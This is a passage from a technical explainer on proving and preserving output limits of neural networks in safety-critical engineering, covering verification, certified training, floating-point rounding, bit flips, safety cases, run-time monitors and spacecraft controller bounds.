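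Such a proof covers very little of the input domain. In one set of questions, each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture may change by at most one brightness level out of 255, a region that makes up about one part in 10⁶⁴⁶⁸ of all possible pictures. This is less of a drawback than it sounds for a picture classifier, since nearly all the rest is meaningless noise and nobody can write down the correct label for every picture. It matters a great deal for a fuel gauge, because proofs for small regions around 10,000 tested states leave the states between those regions uncovered, and Armstrong's pit could be in any of the gaps.

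A proof about one of the power-grid networks covers only part of the input domain, even though the specification consists of physical limits. The network receives the demand for electricity and predicts how the grid should meet it. Additional layers calculate by how much that answer breaks four kinds of rule: power balance at each junction, line limits, generator limits and permitted voltages. Each claim to be proved is that the worst violation stays within a tolerance for demands close to one with a known valid solution, so a proof doesn't rule out a large violation at some other demand.

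The output of the network for the taxiing aircraft has to stay within a range that depends on the input. Researchers had approximated the controller by linear formulas, each for its own piece of the domain, and wanted to know whether the network's output always stays within a margin of the formula's. The real controller takes camera images. To avoid a domain with thousands of dimensions, they put an image generator in front of it, with four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A proof then covers only the images that the generator can produce, and a real camera might produce others.

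The lattice networks are the closest match to the problem of guaranteeing fixed output limits. They have two inputs, each ranging from −2 to 2, and the claim is that the output stays above, or below, a given number for all such inputs. Some of these networks have 67 million weights, but they are easier to analyze than their size suggests because most of the weights are zero and fast methods exist for their special structure.

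For controllers, the usual claim about the whole domain is that the system settles down. Li and colleagues explain how to prove this with a Lyapunov function, a function V of the system's state that is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If every step of the controlled system lowers V, the system moves towards the desired state. For example, suppose each step halves a deviation x, and V = x². The step changes V by 0.25x² − x² = −0.75x², which is negative unless x is 0.

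No such formula is available when the controller is a network, and often V is a network too. The analyst combines the controller, the model of the system and V into one large function that outputs the change in V, then proves an upper limit on that output. Li and colleagues give an example with two state variables, each between −2 and 2. The change is exactly zero at the desired state, so the limit has to be slightly above zero, and in this example it is one millionth.

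The competition's whole-domain questions about controllers involve two to six inputs. Halving the input box along every dimension gives 64 pieces with six inputs, but about 10¹²⁰ with 400. A program can instead split on whether each ReLU is active or inactive, but that is no more promising with thousands of unstable units. Alavi and colleagues found a certificate for a system with 13,659 variables, but it depended on both the system and the network being monotonic.

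VNN-COMP covers networks by themselves. Sasaki describes a companion competition for the behaviour of whole systems that contain a network. The difference matters for a controller because a steering angle of 10 degrees to the left may always be within range, but a car that holds that angle long enough will leave the road.

### Training a network to be easier to verify

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. For x between 0 and 1, both max(0, 10x) − max(0, 9x) and max(0, x) equal x. Interval propagation bounds the first between −9 and 10, and the second between 0 and 1. It can therefore prove that the output never exceeds 2 for the second network but not for the first. Nothing in ordinary training favors the second network.

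Certified training provides a reason by adding a computed worst-case bound to the loss:

loss = (1 − κ) · (ordinary error) + κ · (worst-case error).

Here κ is a number between 0 and 1. For a gauge with an upper limit U, the worst-case error could be max(0, B − U)², where B is the upper bound from interval propagation over a box of inputs. In the example, with U = 2, this term is (10 − 2)² = 64 for the first network and zero for the second. B is a formula in the weights, so gradient descent can reduce the worst-case error like any other error. For a classifier, the box is a small region around each training picture, and the worst-case error is the error for the least favourable scores the bounds allow.

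Interval propagation suits this purpose because it takes little more time than running the network twice. A tighter bound would penalize the network less for errors it can't make, but would slow every training step. In predictor-verifier training, engineers train a second network alongside the first to supply good settings for computing a tighter bound. In linear relaxation, for example, these settings could be the slopes α of the lower lines. Any α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the bound remains valid even if the second network is badly trained, though it will be looser.

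The results for the six classifiers in the competition's certified-training set show the loss in accuracy. "Correct with proof" means that the classifier labels the picture correctly and that no permitted change to the picture can provably change that label.

| Pictures and permitted change (brightness levels) | Network | Correct | Correct with proof | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
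| CIFAR-10, 2 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Ordinary networks label well over 90% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Certified training therefore lowers accuracy by perhaps ten percentage points for a permitted change of two levels and by more than thirty for a change of eight. Ladner and colleagues describe the classifiers trained this way as state of the art.

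The solver's speed also limits these figures. With a permitted change of two levels, it proved 60.3% of the pictures safe for the wide network and 66.0% for the standard one, but it ran out of time on many more pictures for the wide network. If all the unresolved pictures were safe, the figures would be 74.6% and 72.6%, so the results don't establish which network is more robust.

Certified training should reduce accuracy less for a fuel gauge with a fixed range than for a classifier. A classifier has to keep the same answer over a region around every picture, including pictures close to one from another class. A good gauge already stays within its limits, or nearly so, and certified training only has to make that easier to prove. This is a guess based on how the two tasks differ, since the competition's figures cover only classifiers.

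Certified training doesn't by itself guarantee anything about the finished network. The loss is an average over many boxes, and training seldom brings the worst-case term to zero for all of them. The boxes may also leave gaps in the domain. Engineers still have to run a verifier on the finished network, though certified training should make verification easier.

### Why a penalty is not a proof

Adding a penalty for violations to the loss is much weaker than certified training. The penalty is a term such as max(0, f(x) − U)² for each training input x, which depends only on the output at that input, whereas certified training uses a bound over a whole box of inputs. A penalty of zero therefore shows only that the network stays within its limits at the training inputs, which a test would also show. Armstrong's network would have a penalty of zero at every whole number, despite its pit.

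Weight decay acts on the weights, so it affects the output everywhere. But Armstrong asked whether control could in practice be fine enough to reach "every point of the input space". The size of the penalty doesn't answer that question, because the same penalty allows larger outputs in larger networks. Suppose a gauge displays tonnes, with a limit of 5, and its network has one hidden layer of p sigmoid units. If the squares of the output weights add up to S, the output can be as high as √(pS), leaving out the bias. With S = 1, this is about 4.5 tonnes for 20 units, which is below the limit, but 10 tonnes for 100 units and 100 tonnes for 10,000.

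The proof for the 20-unit network comes from the calculation with its final weights. Weight decay helps only because small weights tend to give small bounds. Without the calculation, an engineer can't tell from the training loss which network is safe.

Li and colleagues also describe a way to combine training with checking. A verifier or a search looks for an input that breaks the claim, and the engineers add it to the training data and retrain the network. They repeat this until the verifier proves the claim or they give up. Every round changes the weights, so earlier proofs for parts of the domain no longer apply, and the last check has to cover the whole domain.

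## What can undo a guarantee once the network is in use?

A proof that a neural network gauge stays in range usually assumes exact arithmetic, fixed weights and a stated set of inputs. On an aircraft, the program rounds its numbers, the hardware can fail and the sensors may break. An output can therefore leave its range even if the proof is correct.

### Rounding in the running program

Most networks use single-precision (32-bit floating-point) arithmetic, which rounds every result. Near 1,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 1/16 apart, so if a network adds 1,000,000 to 0.04 and later subtracts 1,000,000, the result is 0.0625 instead of 0.04.

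Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. They darkened pictures until they only just passed a complete verifier, then searched for a permitted change that altered the running network's answer. They tried 64 pictures with five ways of running the networks and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. This success rate doesn't apply to ordinary pictures, because these were made to be borderline.

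The verifier's arithmetic can also fail. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built networks with a hidden fault that a complete verifier overlooked. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) traces the oversight to the software that solved the verifier's mixed-integer programs. Szász and colleagues then built networks whose behaviour depends on the computer's precision or on the order in which it adds numbers. One network labelled 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another. None of the eight verifiers they tested reliably detected the fault.

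All these networks or pictures were chosen to cause trouble. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a better idea of the ordinary risk. The certifier it tests approves a picture if the winning score leads by more than a Lipschitz constant times the permitted change. Its developers had formally proved its code correct, but the proof assumed that the network calculates exactly, without rounding. On three normally trained classifiers, a search found no false approvals of test pictures at the usual size of change. There were false approvals for changes of about two millionths or less.

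Murray then added large constants, which cancel out in exact arithmetic, to one classifier. The classifier still labelled 98.33% of the test pictures correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000. At least 24 of those approvals were false.

For an ordinary fuel gauge, rounding should matter little. Suppose the output is the sum of a bias and the contributions of 20 hidden units, and the absolute values of these terms total at most 50,000 kg. Rounding in that sum then causes an error of less than 0.1 kg. The guarantee still holds if the proof left a margin of 1 kg, but it may fail if the proven maximum is exactly the 5,000 kg limit.

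An exhaustive test on the finished product's software and hardware includes the effects of rounding, but a grid of tests needs an extra margin. A rounded output can jump between neighbouring inputs, however close they are, so it has no Lipschitz constant. If rounding moves any output by at most E, the bound between tests becomes M + K·h/2 + 2E, with one E for the tested output and one for the untested output.

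Rounding also affects monotonic designs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with SoftSign, the activation function x/(|x| + 1), which should never fall as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. The denominator has just passed 16, where the gaps between 32-bit numbers double, and rounding pushes it up by more than x has risen. The drop is only 0.0003 kg on a 5,000 kg scale, but tests at the two corners of a box no longer give its exact limits.

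### Proofs that allow for rounding

Szász and colleagues proved that the bounds from interval propagation hold for the running network if they are computed with the same precision, rounding rules and order of operations as the network. A gauge that always adds numbers in the same order can meet this condition, but a graphics processor that changes the order from run to run may not.

Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds a bound on how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the region. The method also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. If engineers have the network before deployment, they can tighten the rounding bound by running a 64-bit copy to measure the errors. The table shows the percentage of test pictures approved.

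| Pictures | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | Tightened with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothes) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

Accounting for rounding did not reduce the number of approvals for networks that run in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method produced no approvals. The choice of number format may therefore matter more than the choice of verifier.

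Murray checked the theory with Rocq, software that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. The certifier is a separate Python program that has not been verified this way. It calculated the layer constants for the CIFAR-10 network in 19.5 seconds, while the older certifier, which used exact fractions, needed tens of hours.

A more direct approach is to verify the program's code. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 verification tasks in the programming language C, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 weights. For functions with one 32-bit input, they established the right answer by trying every input. Eight general-purpose software verifiers returned, on average, correct verdicts on 11% of the tasks and wrong ones on 3%. The team also translated known violations from the network-verification competition into C. For 2 of the 208 violated claims, none of the known counterexamples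 still violated the claim in C.

Another remedy is to correct the rounding errors. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the weights to multiples of one unit and the values passed between layers to multiples of another. Every exact sum is then a multiple of the product of the two units. If that product is 0.0001 and the calculation is off by 0.00003, rounding to the nearest multiple restores the exact answer. A proof about the exact network therefore also holds for the program.

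### Invalid numbers and the output clip

Rounding errors in the raw output z can't push a clipped result outside the stored limits L and U, because a clip does no arithmetic. It only compares numbers and returns L, U or z. But the stored limits may themselves be slightly off. The 32-bit floating-point number nearest to 0.1 is slightly above 0.1, so an engineer who needs outputs never to exceed 0.1 should store the next number down.

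A formula that equals a clip in exact arithmetic may not have this protection. Min and Azizan's layer for a single lower limit L returns z + max(0, L − z). With L = 1 and z = −100,000,000, the correct answer is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, L − z rounds to 100,000,000, so the layer returns 0. An ordinary clip after the layer would correct this.

Invalid numbers are a bigger problem. When a calculation has no meaningful result, such as 0/0 or infinity minus infinity, floating-point hardware returns a special value called NaN, short for "not a number". Every comparison of size with NaN is false, so its effect on a clip depends on how the programmer wrote the clip. C's `fmaxf` and `fminf` return the larger and smaller of two numbers, but if one is NaN, they return the other.

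| Code for a 0–5,000 kg clip | Result when z is NaN |
|---|---|
| `fminf(5000, fmaxf(0, z))` | 0 kg |
| `fmaxf(0, fminf(5000, z))` | 5,000 kg |
| if z < 0, use 0; if z > 5,000, use 5,000; otherwise keep z | NaN |

The first two versions give the same answer for every real number, but if a fault produces a NaN, one shows an empty tank and the other a full one. Checking for NaN before the clip, and raising an alarm if there is one, avoids both misleading displays.

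A check for NaN may come too late if a hidden layer has already turned the NaN into an ordinary number. Manino and colleagues show a ReLU written as `fmaxf(x, 0.0f)`, which turns NaN into 0. A test can also miss a NaN output if it reports a failure only when the output is below 0 or above 5,000, because both comparisons are false for NaN. The test should instead require the output to be at least 0 and at most 5,000.

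Design-time methods can produce invalid numbers themselves. ConstraintNet's weighted average relies on softmax, which divides one exponential by a sum of exponentials. In 32-bit arithmetic e⁸⁹ is too large and becomes infinity, so a raw number of 89 can lead to infinity divided by infinity. The usual remedy is to subtract the largest raw number from all of them first, which doesn't change the exact result. In Platt's averages, the exponentials can be too small. At a distance of 11 from every centre, the bumps e^(−d²) all round to zero, and the average becomes 0/0.

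### Inputs outside the domain

Guarantees from exhaustive tests, grid tests, weight analysis and corner tests of a monotonic network hold only within a specified input domain. Engineers can protect these guarantees by clipping the inputs. Zakrzewski clips inputs to the network in the same way as inputs to the look-up table it replaces, so that both treat an out-of-domain input alike. An output clip doesn't need an input domain, because it works for any real raw output.

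Clipping a network's inputs keeps its output within a fixed range but can make it less accurate. Suppose a gauge takes the aircraft's tilt as an input, and engineers have proved that it reads within 50 kg of the true quantity for tilts of up to 10 degrees. At 15 degrees, the software passes 10 to the network, so the display is within 50 kg of the right value for 10 degrees. If the true quantity changes by up to 20 kg per degree when the other readings stay the same, the total error can reach 50 + 5 × 20 = 150 kg. Unless the software also raises a warning, the pilot sees a plausible number with no sign that the software changed an input.

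Clipping each input separately also doesn't ensure that the inputs make sense together. A pressure sensor might stick at its full-tank value while an ultrasonic sensor correctly indicates an almost empty tank. Each reading is within its normal limits, but no state of the tank would produce both. Zakrzewski's bounds for the fuel gauge cover only readings that his model of the tank can produce, allowing for the permitted noise.

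For the fixed range, an analyst can avoid this gap by proving the limits over the whole box of sensor readings, including impossible combinations. The bound will probably be looser, but a stuck sensor can't invalidate it. This approach doesn't work for the tolerance, because an impossible combination of readings has no correct fuel quantity.

### Bit flips

Radiation and electrical disturbances can change a bit in memory from 0 to 1 or back without damaging the chip. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues warn in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* that deep networks are often vulnerable to these changes, called soft errors, partly because the specialised chips that run them have a lot of buffer memory.

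The effect depends on which bit changes. A 32-bit number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits. Flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by 0.00000006, while flipping the first exponent bit turns it into 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the first exponent bit of a weight of 1.5 produces NaN. In Armstrong's network, the same flip turns an output weight of 40 into practically zero. If that weight belongs to the first unit, the output at x = 0 falls from −0.0018 to −40.

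Exhaustive testing and weight analysis don't cover weights altered in this way, but for a small network, an analyst could add them to the analysis. The gauge's 141 stored numbers contain 4,512 bits, so repeating the calculation 4,512 times would cover every single-bit flip in the weights. It wouldn't cover flips in intermediate results, or two flips at once.

If a bit flips in the weights, a clip still limits the output as long as the code handles NaN, because the clip's proof holds for any weights. The stored limits also need protection, since one flipped exponent bit can turn a limit of 5,000 into 80,000. A bit flip after the clip can put the final output out of range.

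Forsberg and colleagues describe several defences against soft errors. Engineers can run three copies of the network and take a majority vote on each output, which is effective but triples the computation. Error-correcting codes store extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair a flipped bit. Schorn and colleagues trained a small second network to detect anomalies in the output of a road-sign detector, using several similar pictures in sequence. Running three copies of this second network would add little computation, but engineers would first have to train it correctly.

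### Changed weights

Engineers may also change the weights deliberately, by retraining the network, fine-tuning it with new examples, or quantising it (storing the weights with fewer bits). Each change produces a new function, so the old test results or calculated bounds no longer apply. Some design-time guarantees still hold, depending on what their proofs assume.

| Guarantee | What it assumes about the weights | After the weights change |
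|---|---|---|
| Output clip or scaled sigmoid | nothing | still holds |
| Monotonic network that squares its stored numbers to get the weights | nothing | still holds |
| Monotonic network that resets negative weights to zero during training | no weight is negative | check every sign |
| Average of stored values | every stored value is in range | check every stored value |
| Built-in Lipschitz constant of 1 | no layer increases distances | check every layer, especially after quantisation |
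| Exhaustive test | exactly the tested weights | repeat the test |
| Weight analysis | exactly the analysed weights | repeat it, or bound the effect of the change |

Jia and Rinard's exhaustive test of the aircraft-collision network took less than half a second, so it could easily be repeated if the network were retrained. Retraining is a much bigger problem if the original proof took days.

Differential verification is one way to reuse an old proof. As Murray describes it, it bounds the difference, over a region of inputs, between a network and a version that has been quantised or pruned (had some of its connections removed). If the old gauge provably never exceeds 4,900 kg and the two versions never differ by more than 60 kg, the new gauge never exceeds 4,960 kg. These methods also assume exact arithmetic for both networks, so rounding has to be covered separately.

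For a network with one layer of sigmoids, the analyst can calculate such a bound by hand. Write Δwᵢ for the change in an output weight, Δw₀ for the change in the output bias, and eᵢ for the largest change in the sum entering hidden unit i anywhere in the domain. A sigmoid's output never exceeds 1 and its slope never exceeds 1/4, so

|f_new(x) − f_old(x)| ≤ |Δw₀| + Σᵢ |Δwᵢ| + ¼ Σᵢ |wᵢ|·eᵢ.

For example, changing the second hidden bias in Armstrong's network from −30 to −30.1 can move the output by at most ¼ × 40 × 0.1 = 1. The actual change near x = 3/4 is very close to 1.

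Quantisation can change the output much more. Suppose the 21 output numbers of a fuel gauge lie between −2,000 and 2,000 kg, and engineers round each to one of 255 evenly spaced levels. The levels are about 15.7 kg apart, so rounding moves each number by up to 7.9 kg, and the output by up to about 165 kg. The real change is probably smaller because some rounding errors cancel, but this bound is too large to guarantee a 50 kg tolerance. In deeper networks, changes in early layers can also grow as they pass through later ones.

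If the network keeps learning during flight, engineers would have to repeat the test or analysis after every update. Forsberg and colleagues advise against such learning in safety-critical systems because networks that keep learning are considered the most vulnerable to deliberately misleading inputs.

### In range but wrong

Even if none of these faults occurs, an output can satisfy every limit and still be wrong. Albarghouthi contrasts networks with a program for calculating factorials that Alan Turing proved correct in 1949. Turing could do this because factorials have an exact definition. A proof about a network usually covers only some properties of a right answer.

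A guarantee may leave out the properties that matter for safety. Forsberg and colleagues discuss a network that helps to land an aircraft by recognising objects in camera images. During the approach, it mustn't mistake a motorway for a runway. Close to the ground, it mustn't miss an obstacle on the runway, though mistaking a fire engine for a car hardly matters. "Runway" and "no obstacle" are both permitted outputs, so a limit on the scores wouldn't prevent either mistake.

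Some errors are visible only across several outputs. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, a network that tracks footballers places a player on the right side of the pitch in one video frame and on the left in the next. Each position is possible, but nobody can run that fast. A fuel gauge that shows 3,000 kg, then 1,000 kg a second later, has the same fault. To exclude it, engineers need a limit on the change between readings, based on how fast fuel can leave the tank.

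The software that receives the output can also misinterpret it. Suppose the cockpit display accepts whole numbers up to 4,095 and starts again from 0 above that. A correct output of 5,000 kg would appear as 904 kg. Manino and colleagues point out that errors in converting numbers between types have caused accidents, including the loss of a $370 million rocket.

A proof that the gauge stays within 50 kg of the true quantity rules out many of these errors, but only if the computer model of the tank is accurate. If the model is wrong by 200 kg at some tilt, the gauge can be wrong by up to 250 kg there despite the proof. Zakrzewski therefore suggests that certifying the network may also require certifying the model and the physical sensors.

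## How do safety engineers combine the three strategies?

A regulator approving a neural fuel gauge needs evidence about the network, the tank model and the sensors together. Engineers present this evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Output limits, tests and bounds calculated from the weights can serve as evidence for different parts of the argument.

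### What a safety case has to show

Two computer scientists at the University of York drew up a list of what such an argument would need for a neural network. Kurd and Kelly (2003), in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, set four requirements:

- The network computes the target function, or at least a part of it whose hazards the engineers have dealt with.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable. If it goes on learning, outputs that were right before must not become wrong.
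- It copes with faulty inputs, meaning inputs outside the specified set. This requirement is optional for some applications.
- It produces no hazardous output, whatever the quality of its inputs.

They define a hazardous output as one outside "a specified set or target function". The specified set could be a fixed range, such as 0 to 5,000 kg. The target function part of the definition needs a tolerance, because no trained gauge matches the true quantity exactly, and without a tolerance every reading would count as hazardous.

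The fourth requirement covers unknown inputs as well as known ones. A proof over a limited input domain can't satisfy it alone, but clipping the output can. Kurd and Kelly suggest meeting it with output monitors or bounds. The first requirement is much harder to satisfy, since a clipped gauge that always shows 2,500 kg would fail it.

British defence standards of the time divided safety arguments into those based on analysis and those based on testing. Kurd and Kelly argued that critical applications need both, and that earlier work on networks had relied mostly on performance tests. They also thought that studying a network's outputs for given inputs was not enough, and wanted its individual parameters to have meanings that an engineer could check.

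Testing a sample of inputs cannot prove that a network's outputs stay within a limit, but engineers can prove this without understanding the weights. Jia and Rinard's exhaustive test of a collision-avoidance network checks every input without examining the weights. Interval propagation uses the weights to prove output limits, but nobody has to know what any of them means. Weights that engineers can interpret may still help them see which limits they need.

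### Learning inside fixed bounds

The York group then designed a network with readable parameters, called the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network. Kurd and Kelly based it on an existing type of network that stores its knowledge as fuzzy rules (*Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, 2007). One such rule might be "if the engine speed is about 75%, set the fuel flow to 0.5 kg per second". The rule applies fully at 75% and gradually less as the speed moves away from that value.

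In a common kind of fuzzy system, the output is an average of the rules' outputs, weighted by how strongly each rule applies. Engineers can limit this average in the same way as Platt's averages of stored values. Suppose one rule, for speeds near 75%, can set a fuel flow of 0.4 to 0.6 kg per second, and another, for speeds near 85%, can set 0.6 to 0.9. At 80% both rules apply equally, so the fuel flow lies between 0.5 and 0.75 kg per second, whatever values training gives the rules within their limits.

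Before the network goes into service, the York engineers derive the bounds from a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways in which the controller could cause harm. The bounds then stay fixed, but the network may still adjust its behaviour within them. The guarantee therefore still holds when learning changes the weights, unlike one based on exhaustive testing or an analysis of particular weights.

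Kurd and Kelly (2005), in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, applied the network to a jet engine, where learning lets the controller adapt as the engine wears. As evidence, they walked through the safety analysis and ran simulations on a model of a gas turbine. The constraints, not the simulations, are the basis for the claim that the controller always stays within its bounds.

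In a later paper, *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues explain that a fixed bound may become wrong in an emergency. Their example is engine surge, a violent pulsation of the air in the engine that can cut the thrust or destroy the engine. In normal flight, the controllers keep a 6.6% margin from surge and a turbine blade temperature of 813 °C. If the aircraft is about to hit something, a 1% margin and 1,730 °C are acceptable, because the pilot needs all the thrust available. A controller proven to stay within the normal limits could then contribute to a crash.

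The group also found it impractical to work out the bounds for controllers with several inputs. With one input, an engineer can draw an upper and a lower curve on a graph. With four inputs and ten values of each, the engineer has to justify 10,000 pairs of limits. An engine's controllers also affect one another, so the engineer can't choose the bounds for fuel flow without considering the nozzle and the guide vanes.

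Kurd and colleagues propose software that revises the bounds in flight. It would assess the current risks, rank the goals by importance, search for new control rules and test each one on a detailed engine model before using it. Even a good new controller might make the output jump when it takes over, so extra functions would smooth the change.

This replaces a proof completed before flight with simulations run during flight, and an inaccurate engine model could lead the system to approve a dangerous controller. Kurd and colleagues list the model's accuracy among the problems still to solve. They consider an older scheme, which chooses among controllers prepared in advance, too rigid because a real emergency may not match any of the prepared cases. But the older scheme would be easier to certify, since engineers could check every controller before the aircraft flies.

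### Monitors with a fallback

A run-time monitor is a separate program that checks the network during use. In the arrangement that engineers call simplex, it can also hand control to a simpler system that they already trust:

1. The network calculates an output.
2. The monitor checks the output, and often the state of the whole system, against its limits.
3. If the check succeeds, the output goes through unchanged.
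4. If it fails, the monitor discards the output, switches to the fallback and can warn the crew.

Clipping also keeps an output within limits, but the system goes on using the faulty network without alerting anyone. For a fuel gauge, the fallback could be a coarse look-up table that is always within 150 kg of the true quantity. Suppose the monitor accepts any network output within 200 kg of the table's, the tank holds 200 kg, and the table gives 300 kg.

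| Network's output | Display with a clip | Display with a monitor and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 230 kg | 230 kg | 230 kg |
| 450 kg | 450 kg | 450 kg |
| 2,500 kg | 2,500 kg | 300 kg, with a warning |
| 40,000 kg | 5,000 kg | 300 kg, with a warning |
| none, because the program has stopped | possibly the last value | 300 kg, with a warning |

The monitor catches the 2,500 kg that a clip to the fixed range lets through. It also guarantees that the display is never wrong by more than 350 kg, whatever the network's weights are, because an accepted output is at most 200 kg from the table's value, which is at most 150 kg from the true value.

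The table alone would be wrong by at most 150 kg, so adding the network weakens the guarantee. Tightening the monitor's limit would strengthen the guarantee but cause false alarms. A network that is within 50 kg of the truth can differ from the table by 50 + 150 = 200 kg, so any smaller limit would sometimes reject accurate outputs. The combination makes sense if the network is usually much more accurate than the table and an occasional error of 350 kg is tolerable.

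Weight analysis can narrow this gap. If an analyst has proved the 50 kg tolerance for tilts of up to 10 degrees, the display is within 50 kg of the truth at those tilts as long as the proof's assumptions hold. The monitor's weaker guarantee then matters only at steeper tilts or when something has broken.

For a controller, the monitor also has to act early enough. AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020) concluded that simplex monitors could keep safety adequate if they can detect and intercept out-of-bounds behaviour quickly enough. The report came from an aerospace industry project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration.

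In the York engine, for example, one of the normal objectives is to keep blade temperature from rising faster than 1,320 °C per second. At that rate, the temperature can rise by 66 °C if the monitor and fallback take 0.05 seconds to respond. To keep the blades below 813 °C, the monitor would have to switch to the fallback at 747 °C, or earlier if the blades keep heating after the switch. A clip on the fuel flow acts immediately, so engineers may want both a clip and a monitor.

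The fallback must also be able to recover from the state in which it takes over. If the network has steered a car almost off the road, even a perfectly reliable backup controller may take over too late. The monitor's limits should therefore mark the states from which the fallback can still recover, and engineers have to identify those states through separate tests or proofs.

### Guidance for aviation and functional safety

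Safety standards have been slow to accept neural networks in critical roles. In *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*, Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2007) wrote that networks in safety-related work were typically limited to giving advice because the available methods did not provide the assurance that certification requires.

Aviation's difficulty arises partly because its standards require engineers to specify a system's behaviour explicitly and trace each requirement to the design, for example to lines of source code. Engineers can trace the requirement that the gauge's display never falls below zero to the line of code that clips the output, but not to any particular weight in the network. This gives clipping an advantage in certification, in addition to its simple proof.

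The AVSI project searched the literature and found little research on the safety assurance of machine learning, despite the huge amount on machine learning in general. Its members expected the first machine learning systems in commercial aviation to finish learning before they enter service. Kurd and Kelly had suggested the same restriction in 2003 to keep safety arguments valid.

The project also called for engineers to manage the training data carefully and to check the system at each stage of development. Radek Zakrzewski of Collins Aerospace, presumably the same Zakrzewski who devised the fuel-gauge procedure, was a member of the project.

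Functional safety engineering deals with equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as an emergency shutdown system. A working group of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, wrote guidance for the field in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). The group notes that AI is built with very different methods from those that conventional standards recommend, so developers have to argue for its safety in other ways. The group found no generally agreed norms for good practice.

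The IET group's most relevant advice for output guarantees concerns the input domain. The group considers it critical to use a system only in the environments and contexts where engineers have validated it. By that standard, a fuel gauge that clips its inputs should also warn the crew when it clips them.

The group also recommends controlling changes to the software, data and hardware throughout a system's life. This matters for a proof about a particular set of weights, because a library update that seems harmless can change the order in which the program adds numbers.

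Approval is still not routine, even with these strategies. *Safe Integration of Machine Learning in Aircraft Platforms* (Brown, 2025) calls approval "a formidable task" for anyone who wants to use machine learning in an aircraft.

### Bounding where a spacecraft ends up

*Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) shows how an analyst can prove limits on what a controller achieves instead of on its outputs. The controller is a network that steers a spacecraft to meet another. It receives the spacecraft's position and velocity in a plane (four numbers) and outputs the direction of thrust. It has five hidden layers of 32 units, with 4,450 adjustable numbers in total, and learned from ten million examples of the fastest possible routes.

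Every direction of thrust is a permitted output, so a limit on the output would achieve nothing. Evans and Armellin instead limited how far the spacecraft may be from its target at the closest approach. They combined the position error r and the velocity error v into one number,

L = ½ · (r²/(5 m)² + v²/(0.01 m/s)²),

and required L to be at most 1. An error of 5 metres and 0.01 metres per second gives exactly 1. So does an error of about 7.1 metres with no velocity error, which means that the 5 metres is not a strict limit.

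The input domain was a rectangle of starting positions, 110 metres by 300 metres. The starting velocity was the planned one, so the result doesn't cover a spacecraft that begins slightly too fast. The analysis proceeds as follows:

1. Put the trained network into the equations of motion, so that the starting position determines the whole flight.
2. Calculate the flight from the centre of the rectangle to its closest approach.
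3. Approximate the state at that moment by a polynomial in the distances between the actual starting position and the centre.
4. Estimate the polynomial's error. If it is too large, cut the rectangle in half and start again in each half.
5. Use interval arithmetic to bound the polynomial over each piece, add the estimated error and compare the result with the limit.

Cutting a piece tightens the interval bounds, as it did for Armstrong's network. Suppose the polynomial is 2 + 0.5d − 0.3d², where d runs from −1 to 1 across a piece, and the limit is 2.5. The method treats d and d² as separate numbers between −1 and 1, so its upper bound is 2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.8, which exceeds the limit although the true maximum is about 2.21. After a cut at d = 0, the two halves have upper bounds of 2.15 and 2.35, both below the limit. Smaller pieces also make the approximation more accurate. For the fourth-order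 polynomials used in the study, halving the size of a piece reduces the error bound 32-fold.

The procedure ended with 35 pieces. Thirty of them, covering 92.2% of the rectangle, satisfied the limit. The other five lay along one edge, and the highest bound on L among them was 2.33. Evans and Armellin call these five pieces unsafe, but the bounds can be too high, so some or all of the flights that start there may be acceptable. They note that smaller pieces would give a more detailed result.

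Mission controllers could use this map to decide when to let the network steer. They would use the network if the spacecraft were in one of the 30 safe pieces and moving at the planned velocity, and fall back on a conventional controller otherwise. They would check this once, before the network takes over, so the check would not need to be as fast as a monitor that runs during a manoeuvre.

The bounds are not quite a proof, however. To estimate the polynomial's error, the method measures the total size of its terms of each order, fits a curve of exponential decay to these sizes and reads off the size of the next order. Evans and Armellin describe this as an upper bound, but a simple function shows that it isn't always one. Take

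1/(1 − d/10) = 1 + d/10 + d²/100 + d³/1,000 + …

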